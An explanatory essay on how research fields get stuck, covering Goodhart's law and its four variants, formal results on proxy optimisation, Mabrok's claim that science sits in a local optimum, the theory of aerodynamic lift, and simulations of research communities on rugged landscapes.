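# How research fields get stuck: Goodhart's law, local optima and lock-in in the search for truth

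## Proxies, hill-climbing and local optima: the ideas the argument needs

A research field gets stuck when its members keep improving one approach even though a better one exists that their way of working doesn't lead them to. The field stops making progress toward its *target*, which is what its members really want, such as a true theory or a treatment that works. This can be hard to see, because papers still appear, results still improve slightly, and students still learn the methods.

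No instrument measures how true a theory is, and doctors may wait decades to learn whether a treatment prolongs life. Researchers therefore decide what to do, publish, fund and reward by using a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they are actually aiming for, such as a statistically significant result, a score on a standard test, a change in a blood marker or a count of papers. They also work mostly by making small changes to what they already have, since small changes are easy to try and to judge. A search that accepts only small changes that improve the current position is called *hill-climbing*. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, is the same idea, except that it looks for a low point instead of a high one.

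Relying on a proxy and searching by small steps can each mislead a field on their own. Even if the measure is right, the search may stop at a lower peak because every small step from there leads down. If the measure departs from the target, even a good search will lead the field toward the wrong place.

### A field with three choices

Suppose a field faces three yes-or-no choices: whether to adopt a new instrument, whether to adopt a new theory for interpreting its readings, and whether to run experiments for years instead of months. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, then 000 is the old way of working and 111 makes all three changes. The eight combinations form a *landscape*, in which each combination is a place and its height is its worth. Two places are neighbours if they differ in only one choice. The heights below are invented, but it is plausible that the new instrument mostly produces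 confusion without the new theory, and that the three changes pay off only together.

| Starting point | True worth | Climbing on true worth ends at | Proxy score | Climbing on the proxy ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.60 | 000 | 0.60 | 000 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 000 | 0.50 | 000 |
| 010 | 0.45 | 000 | 0.45 | 000 |
| 001 | 0.40 | 000 | 0.00 | 000 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 111 | 0.55 | 110 |
| 101 | 0.45 | 111 | 0.05 | 000 or 110 |
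| 011 | 0.50 | 111 | 0.10 | 110 |
| 111 | 0.90 | 111 | 0.50 | 110 |

A field that starts at 100 has the new instrument and nothing else. Its members can drop the instrument (0.60), add the theory (0.55) or lengthen the experiments (0.45). The single change that gains most is dropping the instrument, which takes the field to 000. The search stops there because all three neighbours of 000 are worth less than 0.60. This makes 000 a *local optimum*, a position that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. The best position, 111, is the *global optimum*. Half of the possible starting points (000, 100, 010 and 001) lead to 000 and a final value of 0.60. Changing two choices at once would not improve on 000 either, since 110, 101 and 011 are worth 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50. To reach 111, the field's members would have to change all three choices together or accept results below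 0.60 for two steps.

A landscape with many separate peaks is called *rugged*. This one has only two, which exist because the choices depend on one another. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) borrows the idea of ruggedness from the NK model, a family of artificial landscapes with this kind of dependence, and applies it to science as a whole.

Now suppose the field's members judge work by papers per year instead of true worth, and that long experiments lose 0.4 on this score because they are slow to publish. The score is then 0.50 at 111 and 0.55 at 110, so a field that already works in the best possible way will cut its experiments short to raise its score, and end at a true worth of 0.55. No starting point leads to 111 any more. (From 101 the two best steps tie, and one leads on to 110, the other to 000.) A more thorough search would not help, because anyone who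 compared all eight scores would pick 000. Restoring the right measure would not get a field out of 000 either, because every single step from there also lowers true worth.

However, following the same proxy increases true worth for fields at five of the eight starting points and leaves it unchanged for those at two. Only the field at 111 loses worth. Its loss of 0.35 is large, but a field that started at random would still gain slightly on average by following this rather bad measure.

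*Path dependence* means that where a field ends up depends on where it started and on the order of early events. In the same example, a field at 100 that judges by true worth falls back to 000 if its members compare all three steps and take the best one. If they happen to try changing the theory first, they see an improvement from 0.50 to 0.55, keep it, and are then one step from 0.90, so the less careful search does better here by luck.

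*Lock-in* is the state of a field that stays with an approach because of what it would lose by switching. Researchers at 000 might know that 111 is worth more and still stay, if new equipment, retraining and some years without papers would set them back by more than the 0.30 they would gain. A field can also be locked in to the best approach.

*Exploration* means trying untested approaches, and *exploitation* means improving the one that now looks best. A field at 000 that tries a neighbouring approach loses between 0.10 and 0.20 while it does so, but may find a way to 111. A field at 111 that does the same loses between 0.35 and 0.45 and finds nothing better. Concentrating everyone on one approach is therefore wasteful in some positions and sensible in others, but the members of a field don't have the table, so they can't look up which position they are in.

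### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people optimise for the proxy. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money in the economy. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for exactly the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

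The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is much stronger than the original. Goodhart described a tendency for observed relations to break down once people try to use them for control. Strathern's version allows no exceptions, and taken literally it is false, because many measures remain useful after they become targets.

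Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms covered by the single slogan. Suppose G is the goal, M is the metric that stands in for it, and someone keeps only the cases where M is high.

In the *regressional* kind, the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Selecting for high M selects for both high G and lucky noise, so G will on average be lower than M. This happens with any inexact metric, even if nobody cheats. Published findings are an example, because journals favour statistically significant results. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, and about half of the papers replicated by the usual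 test of significance. As the replicators point out, part of the drop in effect size is expected from selection on a noisy measure, because they chose only positive results to repeat.

Selection explains only part of why replications find smaller effects than the original studies. Low rigour and questionable research practices are also usually cited, and the replications can't show how much each contributes. The data do fit the less dramatic half of the regressional model, in which selected cases are still better than average. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) combined each original with its replication, using methods that included corrections for selection. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals, but they still pointed to a real effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method.

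The *extremal* kind arises because a relation that holds over the ordinary range of a metric may fail at its far end. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, G equals M plus one constant up to some value of M, and M plus a different constant beyond it. People who learned the relation below that value and then push past it are relying on a rule that no longer applies. Publication counts are an example. Wager, Singhvi and Kleinert (2015), in *Too much of a good thing?*, examined authors in four medical specialties from 2008 to 2012. Some 99% of them had fewer than 20 publications in the five years, but 24 authors had at least 25 in a single year, more than one every ten working days. Among ordinary authors it is reasonable to read a longer list as a sign of more research done. At a paper a fortnight, the list may instead reflect loose rules about who counts as an author, or even fraud. *A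 survey of biomedical journals to detect editorial bias and nepotistic behavior* warns that a statistician who contributes to many projects, or a senior researcher who oversees them, can honestly reach such totals. Even then, the count no longer measures one person's research in the way it does for everyone else.

The *causal* kind requires an intervention. A metric and a goal may be correlated because one thing causes both, or because a chain of causes connects them, and someone who acts directly on the metric can change it without changing the goal. In the simplest model, a person sets the metric M to a chosen value, after which M carries no information about the goal G. HDL cholesterol, the "good cholesterol", is an example from medicine. *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease* reports that the Framingham Heart Study followed 2,815 men and women for 12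 years and found that low HDL predicted coronary heart disease, which later and larger studies confirmed. Drug companies then developed compounds to raise HDL. The cleanest test was of dalcetrapib, because it raised HDL by 30% without changing LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol. According to *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a trial in 15,871 patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome found no effect on cardiovascular events over 2.6 years.

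Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. *CANHEART* describes carriers of a gene variant that raises HDL. Based on the old correlation, they should have had a 13% lower risk of heart attack. Their odds were 0.99 times those of other people, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.11, which only just excludes the predicted 0.87. Results for other drugs in dalcetrapib's class are harder to interpret. Torcetrapib increased the risk of death, but *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) explains that it did so through unintended effects elsewhere in the body, so its failure is weak evidence about HDL. Anacetrapib did reduce coronary events, with odds of 0.91 against placebo. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* gives the usual explanation, which is that the drug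 lowers LDL.

In the *adversarial* kind, other people have goals of their own. Someone attaches a reward to the metric, so an agent who used to want only G′ now wants G′ + M. The agent looks for a cause of M that the designer of the reward overlooked or assumed was constant, and manipulates it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. This seems to have happened with letters to medical journals. Each letter adds a publication to an author's record, and language models have made letters very easy to write. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* cites a 376% increase, following the spread of generative AI, in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of writing any, and attributes the behaviour to incentives that reward volume. The figure doesn't measure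 the quality of the letters, so some of the increase may be honest work by people who write more easily with help. But editors report near-identical critiques arriving within days of a study's publication, which makes it unlikely that honest work explains most of the increase.

The four kinds often occur together, and the distinction matters mainly because they call for different responses. More data shrinks regressional error but doesn't help when a blood marker was never a cause of the disease. Nor would an honest workforce have kept the HDL drugs from failing.

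### When pushing a proxy up does harm

*Proxy failure* here means that pushing the proxy up makes the target worse or no longer improves it. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with a slightly wider meaning, any divergence between proxy and target. One of their examples is science, where the goal is good research and the proxy is publication metrics. They argue that using an imperfect proxy always creates pressure toward divergence, but that the two diverge only where nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure.

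Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks for exact conditions. The model comes from a 2020 paper on AI by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and it describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them because the others are hard to measure. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each feature has a minimum level.

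These assumptions imply that if the process of raising the proxy settles at the proxy's maximum, every unmeasured feature is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose some unmeasured feature were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the budget, and spending that on a measured feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. Neth illustrates this with a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first research improves. Then time runs short, and the department begins to give up what the count leaves out, such as significance and originality, until it publishes many variations on one paper.

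The theorem alone does not show harm, because it does not establish that having the unmeasured features at their floor is bad. Neth adds two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. If that holds, pushing the proxy to its limit never reaches the best state, though it may still improve on the current one. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current state. If that holds, pushing the proxy to its limit leads to a worse state than doing nothing.

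A case with two features shows how the conditions come apart. Let *x* be the quantity of papers and *y* their significance (Neth's own labels are happiness and beauty). True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best state within the budget has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. The proxy counts only *x*. Maximizing it drives *y* to zero, which leaves 2^*x* = 19, so *x* and the true value are both about 4.25. Minimal Balance holds, because the best state has plenty of *y*. Although the proxy, the budget and the final state are the same wherever the department starts, whether maximizing the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. From (3,3), true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, and Actual Balance holds. From (2,2), it rises from 4 to about 4.25, and Actual Balance fails.

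The route also matters, although Neth's theorem does not cover it. Suppose the department at (3,3) first uses up its spare budget and leaves *y* alone for as long as it can. True value climbs to nearly 6.6. After that, every gain in *x* reduces *y*, and at (4,2) true value is back at 6. The last quarter-point of *x* lowers *y* by two points. The department that began at (2,2) would also pass through (4,2), and would have done far better to stop there. A floor on *y* can stop a department at that point. If referees refused any paper that took *y* below 2, maximising the count would end at (4,2) from either start. The department that began at (3,3) would lose no true value, and the one that began at (2,2) would gain 2.

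Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, called compactness, under which the loss from pushing the proxy can grow without limit. Neth objects that this condition guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and that it excludes any true value with a lower limit, although proxies can obviously fail even when things can get only so bad. The balance conditions avoid both problems. Like the theorem, though, they describe only what happens in the long run, so a field can't use the model to predict how soon the damage will start.

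Other work concerns how a proxy's errors are distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error, and study how the expected G changes as one keeps only cases with higher and higher M. If goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising without limit. If the two are also independent, each extra point of M raises the expected goal by a fixed amount, the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the variances. With a variance of 3 for the goal and 1 for the error, that is three quarters of a point. But the correlation between proxy and goal *within* the selected group shrinks to zero, so someone who studied only the top scorers would wrongly conclude that the proxy was no longer worth using. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

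Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, can reverse the result. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is small. Very high scores then consist almost entirely of error, and the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum as the threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds a similar pattern across several distributions. Optimisation is useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. On this reasoning, a field is at less risk from a measure that is merely imprecise than from one that occasionally gives an extremely high score by chance.

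Proxies often help, and there is still reason to use an imperfect one because measuring the real target takes resources. In the two-feature example, the best state has about 2.4 more true value than the state the proxy leads to. If finding and pursuing true value would use up more than that, a department does better to maximise the count, even all the way to its limit. A less demanding policy, which Neth favours with reservations, is to push a proxy while things improve, stop when they get worse, and look for a better one. People then need only to tell whether true value is rising or falling, which is easier than measuring it but still hard when the effects arrive late or something else is changing at the same time.

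## The claim that science as a whole settles into local optima

A made-up field with three choices can get stuck at 000, and the table shows that it is stuck. In April 2026 Mabrok, of Qatar University, argued that the whole body of scientific knowledge is stuck at a local optimum in the same way, because historical accidents decided which theories and mathematical tools came first and researchers have been improving those ever since. He accepts that current theories are successful and contain genuine knowledge, but he thinks scientists could express that knowledge with much better concepts, mathematics and methods.

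### The model and four kinds of lock-in

Let *f* be a framework, a whole package of concepts, mathematics and methods. Its explanatory cost C(*f*) combines three things: what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to compute predictions from it, and how far it obscures the structure of nature. Low cost is good, so the hills of the earlier example become valleys. Science then moves by the rule

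*f*(t+1) = *f*(t) − η∇C(*f*(t)).

The gradient ∇C points in the direction in which cost rises fastest, so subtracting it moves science towards lower cost. The step size η represents how quickly researchers absorb small changes. Mabrok argues that ∇C is close to zero at today's framework, so no small change helps much, and that a quite different framework has a lower cost but can't be reached through small improvements. He expects this landscape to be rugged because the choices within a framework interact too. For example, adopting calculus favours continuous models over discrete ones.

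He names four mechanisms that keep science in a local optimum. *Cognitive* lock-in comes from habits of thought. People find linear relations easier than nonlinear ones, so physicists treat nonlinear effects as small corrections where they can and call a system intractable where they can't. *Formal* lock-in comes from mathematics and notation. In 1878 William Clifford published a geometric algebra that covers much of what physicists now do with vectors, tensors and other separate tools, but it lost out to a vector calculus that was less general and easier to teach. *Institutional* lock-in comes from training, funding and peer review. Someone who proposes a new formalism for fluid dynamics must persuade reviewers who learned the old one. *Sociopolitical* lock-in comes from wars and rivalries between states. The Manhattan Project moved a generation of physicists into weapons work, and after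 the war nuclear and particle physics received enormous funding while fluid dynamics got comparatively little.

Parts of this are familiar from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), described long periods of work within a shared framework, broken by rare upheavals. Mabrok reads the long periods as descents into a valley and the upheavals as jumps out of it. Imre Lakatos observed that research programmes can survive long after they begin to degenerate, which happens when their supporters explain away failures instead of predicting new facts. On Mabrok's account, they survive because the difficulty of switching can outweigh the benefit of a better programme.

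However, the equation doesn't fit the mechanisms well. In the equation, science follows C itself, but the text describes researchers following tractability, accessible data and institutional reward, which are proxies for C. A field that follows rewards stops where small steps no longer increase them, even though such steps might still lower C. The problem would then be bad incentives, which are easier to change than the shape of a landscape. The equation also omits the difficulty of switching frameworks. Mabrok represents this difficulty as the barrier between two valleys, but C measures only how well a framework explains, and having to retrain a profession doesn't make a theory explain less. If the difficulty of switching is what holds researchers back, a field could be locked in even on a landscape with a single valley.

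### Aerodynamic lift as a test

Mabrok calls the theory of lift his "paradigm case". The case includes a dispute that ended a century ago and another that continues today.

Early aircraft designers needed to calculate lift, the upward force on a wing. In 1894 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed what became the circulation theory, which treats the flow as a smooth stream plus a motion that circulates around the wing, with lift proportional to the strength of the circulation. David Bloor's history *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011) describes how mathematical physicists in the Cambridge tradition rejected the theory because it treats air as an ideal fluid without viscosity, and circulation can't start from rest in such a fluid. They wanted an explanation based on the exact equations for a viscous fluid. Ludwig Prandtl's group at Göttingen came from an engineering tradition that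 was more at ease with idealisations. They accepted the theory because it gave usable answers, and extended it from the cross-section of a wing to the whole wing.

At Cambridge, the proxy for a good theory was derivation from exact equations, and it kept able people away from the approach that worked. The British accepted that approach in the 1920s. Mabrok attributes this to wartime momentum rather than new evidence, and says the theory became standard because the nations that used it built the aircraft that won the wars. But the British took the theory from the Göttingen group after that group's side had lost the war in 1918. There was also new evidence from the mid-1920s, when L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, measured the airflow around a wing and found about as much circulation as the theory required. Still, the episode shows a community stuck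 on an inferior approach for some thirty years. It is unusually easy to establish that a better one existed, because a rival community was using it at the time.

The current dispute concerns a gap in the theory that won. For a wing section in an ideal fluid, the possible steady flows are

*u* = *u*₀ + Γ*u*₁,

where *u*₀ is the flow without circulation, *u*₁ is a circulating flow of unit strength, and Γ is the amount of circulation. The lift is *L* = ρ*U*Γ, with ρ the density of the air and *U* its speed far from the wing. Every value of Γ satisfies the equations of motion, so the equations determine everything except the lift. The German mathematician Martin Kutta closed the gap with a rule that now bears his name. At a sharp trailing edge the calculated speed is infinite for every Γ except one, and the Kutta condition selects that one. On a body with no sharp edge, nothing becomes infinite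 and the rule selects nothing.

No real trailing edge is perfectly sharp. Taha (2026), in *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"*, says that rounding often reduces lift by less than 10% from the value Kutta's theory predicts. But in simulations of one type of aerofoil at an angle of 2°, only slight rounding reduced it by about 30%.

Gonzalez and Taha (2022), in *A Variational Theory of Lift*, proposed a different rule, which is to choose the Γ that minimises

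S(Γ) = ½∫ρ|*u*·∇*u*|² d*V*.

In a steady flow, *u*·∇*u* is the acceleration of the fluid at each point, so the rule selects the flow with the least total squared acceleration, weighted by density. Its inspiration was Gauss's principle of least constraint (1829), which holds that a constrained system departs as little as possible from the motion it would have if free. Heinrich Hertz later worked out a special case. Both had fallen out of use, and Taha cites a textbook author's remark that English-language writers had barely tolerated Gauss's principle as a "clever but essentially useless academic curiosity". As the trailing edge becomes sharper, the new rule's answer approaches Kutta's. The rule also gives an answer for rounded shapes, and *Lagrangians for variational formulations of the Navier-Stokes equation* (2023) credits it with making lift on smooth shapes calculable for the first time.

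Mabrok sees this as going back to an earlier choice and taking the other option, since the pioneers of flight could have used the same principle. He recommends this strategy generally, and hopes AI could help with it even though AI systems learn from the existing literature.

Critics have attacked both the theory's predictions and its basis. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Just keep flying*, David Peters and Robert Ormiston concluded in a 2024 reply that no rule for choosing Γ can come from first principles within ideal-flow theory, so the Kutta condition has to remain an empirical assumption. Peters also recalled the first reaction: "Everybody knew this thing was crazy wrong, but we couldn't figure out why." Although that remark could be quoted as evidence of lock-in because it puts the verdict before the reasons, there was a plain reason to reject the theory. It predicts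 no lift for a flat plate tilted to the wind, but Peters points out that a sheet of plywood held to a car roof by a bungee cord will fly off.

Taha grants that this prediction surprised the theory's developers, but argues that it follows from assumptions that Kutta's theory shares. In a steady flow without rotation, pressure depends on the square of the speed, so reversing the flow over a tilted plate leaves the lift unchanged. But the reversed flow meets the plate tilted nose-down instead of nose-up, and since the plate's two ends are alike, it should push the plate down as hard as the original flow pushed it up. The lift must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero. Kutta's theory avoids this only by allowing infinite speed at the front edge, a flaw that troubled Kutta enough that he delayed publication by nearly eight years. Taha's argument defends the theory's consistency well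 but its predictions poorly, because real plates do produce lift, as Kutta's theory predicts despite its inconsistency.

Karthik Duraisamy, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, gave the most precise version of the criticism about origins in *Gauss Principle in Incompressible Flow* (2025). He explains that Gauss's principle applies at a single instant and determines the acceleration for a given velocity. For a steady flow the answer is "no change" whatever Γ is, so the principle can't be used to choose between values of Γ. Minimising S over Γ compares different velocities, which is a separate assumption. Taha now agrees, in *On the Mathematical Analysis and Physical Implications of the Principle of Minimum Pressure Gradient* (2026), that the lift rule doesn't follow directly from the principle, and describes the rule as an additional criterion in the same spirit.

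The theory's scope has narrowed as well. UC Irvine's announcement, *Pursuit of 'Useless' Knowledge Leads to New Theory of Lift*, listed wings whose only sharp edge is at the front among the cases the theory covered. An ordinary wing in reversed flow has that shape, and Taha now says the theory doesn't apply to it. He quotes Peters and Ormiston as accepting that the theory's predictions are "entirely reasonable" for conventional wings with sharp or rounded trailing edges.

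So the neglected principle led to a useful answer to a question that Kutta's rule can't address, but that is much less than a superior framework. Mabrok writes that Taha stepped outside the Newtonian framework entirely, but Taha and Peters agree that Gauss's principle is equivalent to Newton's laws. Mabrok also presents a wider principle from Taha's group, that of minimum pressure gradient, as an alternative to the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous fluids. Taha has since proved that a smooth flow obeys the principle exactly when it obeys the equations, so the two make the same predictions. One can still be more convenient than the other, and the new form extends naturally to flows represented by neural networks.

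### Objections and replies

The most obvious of the objections Mabrok considers is that scientific revolutions do happen. He replies that they are too rare and change too little, since physicists gave up determinism in quantum mechanics but kept differential equations, and gave up absolute space and time in relativity but kept the calculus of smooth surfaces. But judging that revolutions change too little requires knowing how far away the better frameworks are. Physicists would also have kept differential equations if these were simply a good way to describe nature.

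Another objection is that data leave little room for alternative frameworks. Mabrok answers that data constrain a framework's predictions but not its form. Newton's mechanics and Lagrange's later reformulation make identical predictions, yet Lagrange's extends much more easily to fields and to general relativity. He is right about that, but the example doesn't show that anyone was trapped, because physicists found both forms, teach both and use whichever suits the problem.

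A more technical difficulty comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible landscapes. Hill-climbing is therefore no worse on average than the alternatives. Mabrok replies that regularities in nature make some landscapes far more likely than others, and that some methods are better on those landscapes. The reply is sound, but regularity could equally favour hill-climbing, which does best where nearby positions have similar worth. Mabrok offers no evidence about which methods suit the landscape that science actually faces.

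He also doesn't address the problem that nobody has measured C(*f*). Its three components have no units and no weights. Kutta's theory is quick to use but doesn't cover rounded edges, while the variational theory handles rounded edges but fails on flat plates. Which has the lower C(*f*) depends on how much one cares about each shape and about ease of calculation. If we can't rank two theories of one force on one object, we are far from ranking all possible frameworks for all of science. The update rule requires even more, because it subtracts a gradient from a framework, and no one has defined what it would mean to move a small distance from set theory towards category theory.

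Most of Mabrok's cases also lack an alternative that has done better. He lists what a dominant framework leaves out, often in cautious terms. He writes that a systems-level biology "might prove more natural" than one centred on genes, and that the view of neurons as the brain's basic units "may constitute a local minimum". In chemistry, he points out that quantum mechanics contains no bonds, only a continuous density of electrons, and that Richard Bader's theory describes molecules by the shape of that density. Bader's theory handles metals and some ring-shaped molecules more cleanly, but Mabrok doesn't show that chemists who gave up bonds would predict more or make better drugs. Clifford's algebra turns Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism into one, which is elegant but changes no prediction. His best candidates are probably in statistics, where he argues that several alternatives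 to significance testing are better and already available.

### The problems that he calls unsolved

Mabrok also uses famous unsolved problems to support his argument, suggesting that they may be hard partly because of the language scientists use to pose them. His main example is the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a viscous fluid in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. He notes that real fluids consist of separate molecules, and suspects that treating them as continuous makes the mathematics intractable.

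Five months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled the problem with a proof that a flow governed by the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that the proof checker Lean verified it.

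The result partly weakens Mabrok's argument and partly supports it. The agents answered the question as mathematicians had posed it, without replacing the equations by a discrete model, so the old formalism wasn't the obstacle. The problem needed a far larger search. But the answer supports his view that the continuous description is only an approximation. The OpenAI researcher Ven Chandrasekaran, quoted in Wang Fang's Chinese-language report *OpenAI称破解数学"千禧年难题"* (2026), explained that a fluid in a perfectly normal starting state can reach infinite speed under the equations. No real liquid or gas can do that, so under some conditions the equations must stop describing reality.

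Another of Mabrok's examples is quark confinement, the fact that quarks never appear alone. The closest Millennium Prize problem is the one on Yang-Mills theory and the mass gap. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses the Navier-Stokes result and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but reports no solution to the Yang-Mills problem. Mabrok's other examples were a theory of turbulence, an explanation of high-temperature superconductivity and a quantum theory of gravity. It is harder to tell when these are solved, because a single proof wouldn't settle them. But an unsolved problem is weak evidence that a field is stuck in a local optimum, since a field on the right path to a difficult result will also have problems it can't yet solve. The Navier-Stokes problem was open for about 90 years before it was solved using existing mathematics.

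### Moving landscapes and saddle points

The function C(*f*) does not depend on time, yet research changes its value for a given framework. Mabrok himself remarks that Bayesian statistics used to require impractical calculations and that computers have removed this disadvantage. The barrier came down, so researchers did not have to leap across it. Gonzalez and Taha's theory also benefited from computers, since Kutta had no simulations against which to test a rule for rounded wings. An instrument or machine built for another purpose may therefore free a stuck field without any change in the field's habits. New observations can also turn the best available framework into a poor one, so even a field that once found the global optimum would have to keep exploring.

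A flat point also need not be a trap. For example, the cost C = *x*² − *y*² has zero gradient at (0,0), as Mabrok's thesis requires. Changing *x* raises the cost, but changing *y* by 0.1 lowers it by 0.01, and going further lowers it more. Such a point is called a *saddle*, and a field at one needs to try more directions rather than jump.

Saddles may be far more common than true minima when there are many dimensions. A flat point is a minimum only if the surface curves upwards from it in every direction. If each of 20 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one flat point in a million would be a minimum. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Yann Dauphin and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that saddles, not poor local minima, are the main obstacle in training neural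 networks. They drew on studies of random surfaces in which nearly all the flat points far above the lowest level are saddles. If science resembles those surfaces, a field that is truly stuck is probably already close to the best it could do. This is a problem for Mabrok, who cites the enormous number of dimensions as a reason to expect traps.

But he also appeals to the NK model, which gives a different result. Each position in it is a set of N yes-or-no choices. When every choice affects the value of every other, the heights of neighbouring positions are independent random numbers, so a position is higher than all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N+1). With 20 choices, that makes nearly 50,000 local optima among about a million positions. When the choices don't interact at all, there is exactly one local optimum. Whether high dimension helps a field escape local optima or traps it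 in them therefore depends on how strongly the choices interact, and no one has measured that for scientific frameworks. Even without a local optimum, a field can stay near a saddle for a long time if only a few directions lead to improvement and the first steps along them gain very little.

### Could successful science have gone otherwise?

Mabrok closes by suggesting that aliens might develop a science that makes the same predictions as ours but is unrecognisable in form. Philosophers have long argued over cases like this.

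Ian Hacking set out the dispute in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), with Andrew Pickering's history of particle physics, *Constructing Quarks* (1984), as a leading example. On the contingency view, physics could have developed without quarks and been just as successful by its own standards, but not equivalent to the physics we have. If that is right, science could have ended up in several good places, but it doesn't follow that it ended up in one of the worse ones, which is what Mabrok needs to show.

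The physicist Steven Weinberg defended convergence in his essay *Sokal's Hoax* (1996), predicting that if we ever translated another civilisation's scientific works, we would find the same laws as our own. Mabrok's aliens are consistent with this, because a science that makes the same predictions in another form is what a translator would hope to find. The history of lift also gives Weinberg some support, since Lanchester in England, Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia arrived at the circulation theory separately. However, they had all learned much the same European mathematics, so their agreement is weak evidence about a civilisation that hadn't.

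Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) comes closer to supporting Mabrok's claim. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of another that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists came to prefer. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that particles from all over a parent's body collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material. If this has happened so often, today's scientists are probably missing good theories too.

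The record is also encouraging, because in each of Stanford's cases somebody did eventually think of the alternative. The obstacle was different from the one in Mabrok's model. Darwin was held back because he hadn't thought of an alternative, rather than because each step towards it would have made his theory worse. In a later paper, *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science*, Stanford argues that professional careers, peer review and large-scale state funding have made scientists less willing to pursue theories that break with accepted ones. This is close to Mabrok's institutional lock-in, but Stanford bases his argument on the history of how scientists work and doesn't need to assume anything about the shape of a landscape.

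## What simulations of research communities show

Nobody can measure the landscape that real scientists search, but a programmer can invent one and check whether simulated researchers find its best position. Economists, philosophers and management scholars have built such simulations to study how a community should share results and whom its members should copy or promote. The simulated researchers follow a few simple rules, so the simulations are evidence about real communities only where real scientists behave in roughly the same way.

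### Copying on a rugged landscape

Mabrok appeals to the NK model, in which the number K sets how rugged the landscape is. Each position is a set of N yes-or-no choices, and its value is the average of the contributions from those choices. Each contribution depends on that choice and K others. With N = 20 and K = 5, each contribution depends on six choices, which have 64 possible combinations. The program draws a random number for each combination, separately for each of the 20 contributions. This gives 1,280 numbers, which determine the values of about a million positions.

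With K = 5, changing one choice also alters about five other contributions, so a change that improves one thing often makes another worse. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) gives the example of a team developing a drug. A machine-learning tool may help them only if the team's assumptions about the disease and the patients are right.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman put 100 simulated problem-solvers on landscapes of this kind in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). In each round, a problem-solver looked at the positions of their contacts and copied the best one if it beat their own. Otherwise they changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. When everyone could see everyone else, the group's average rose quickly and then stopped improving. When the problem-solvers stood in a line and saw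 only their immediate neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, but the group's average ended up higher.

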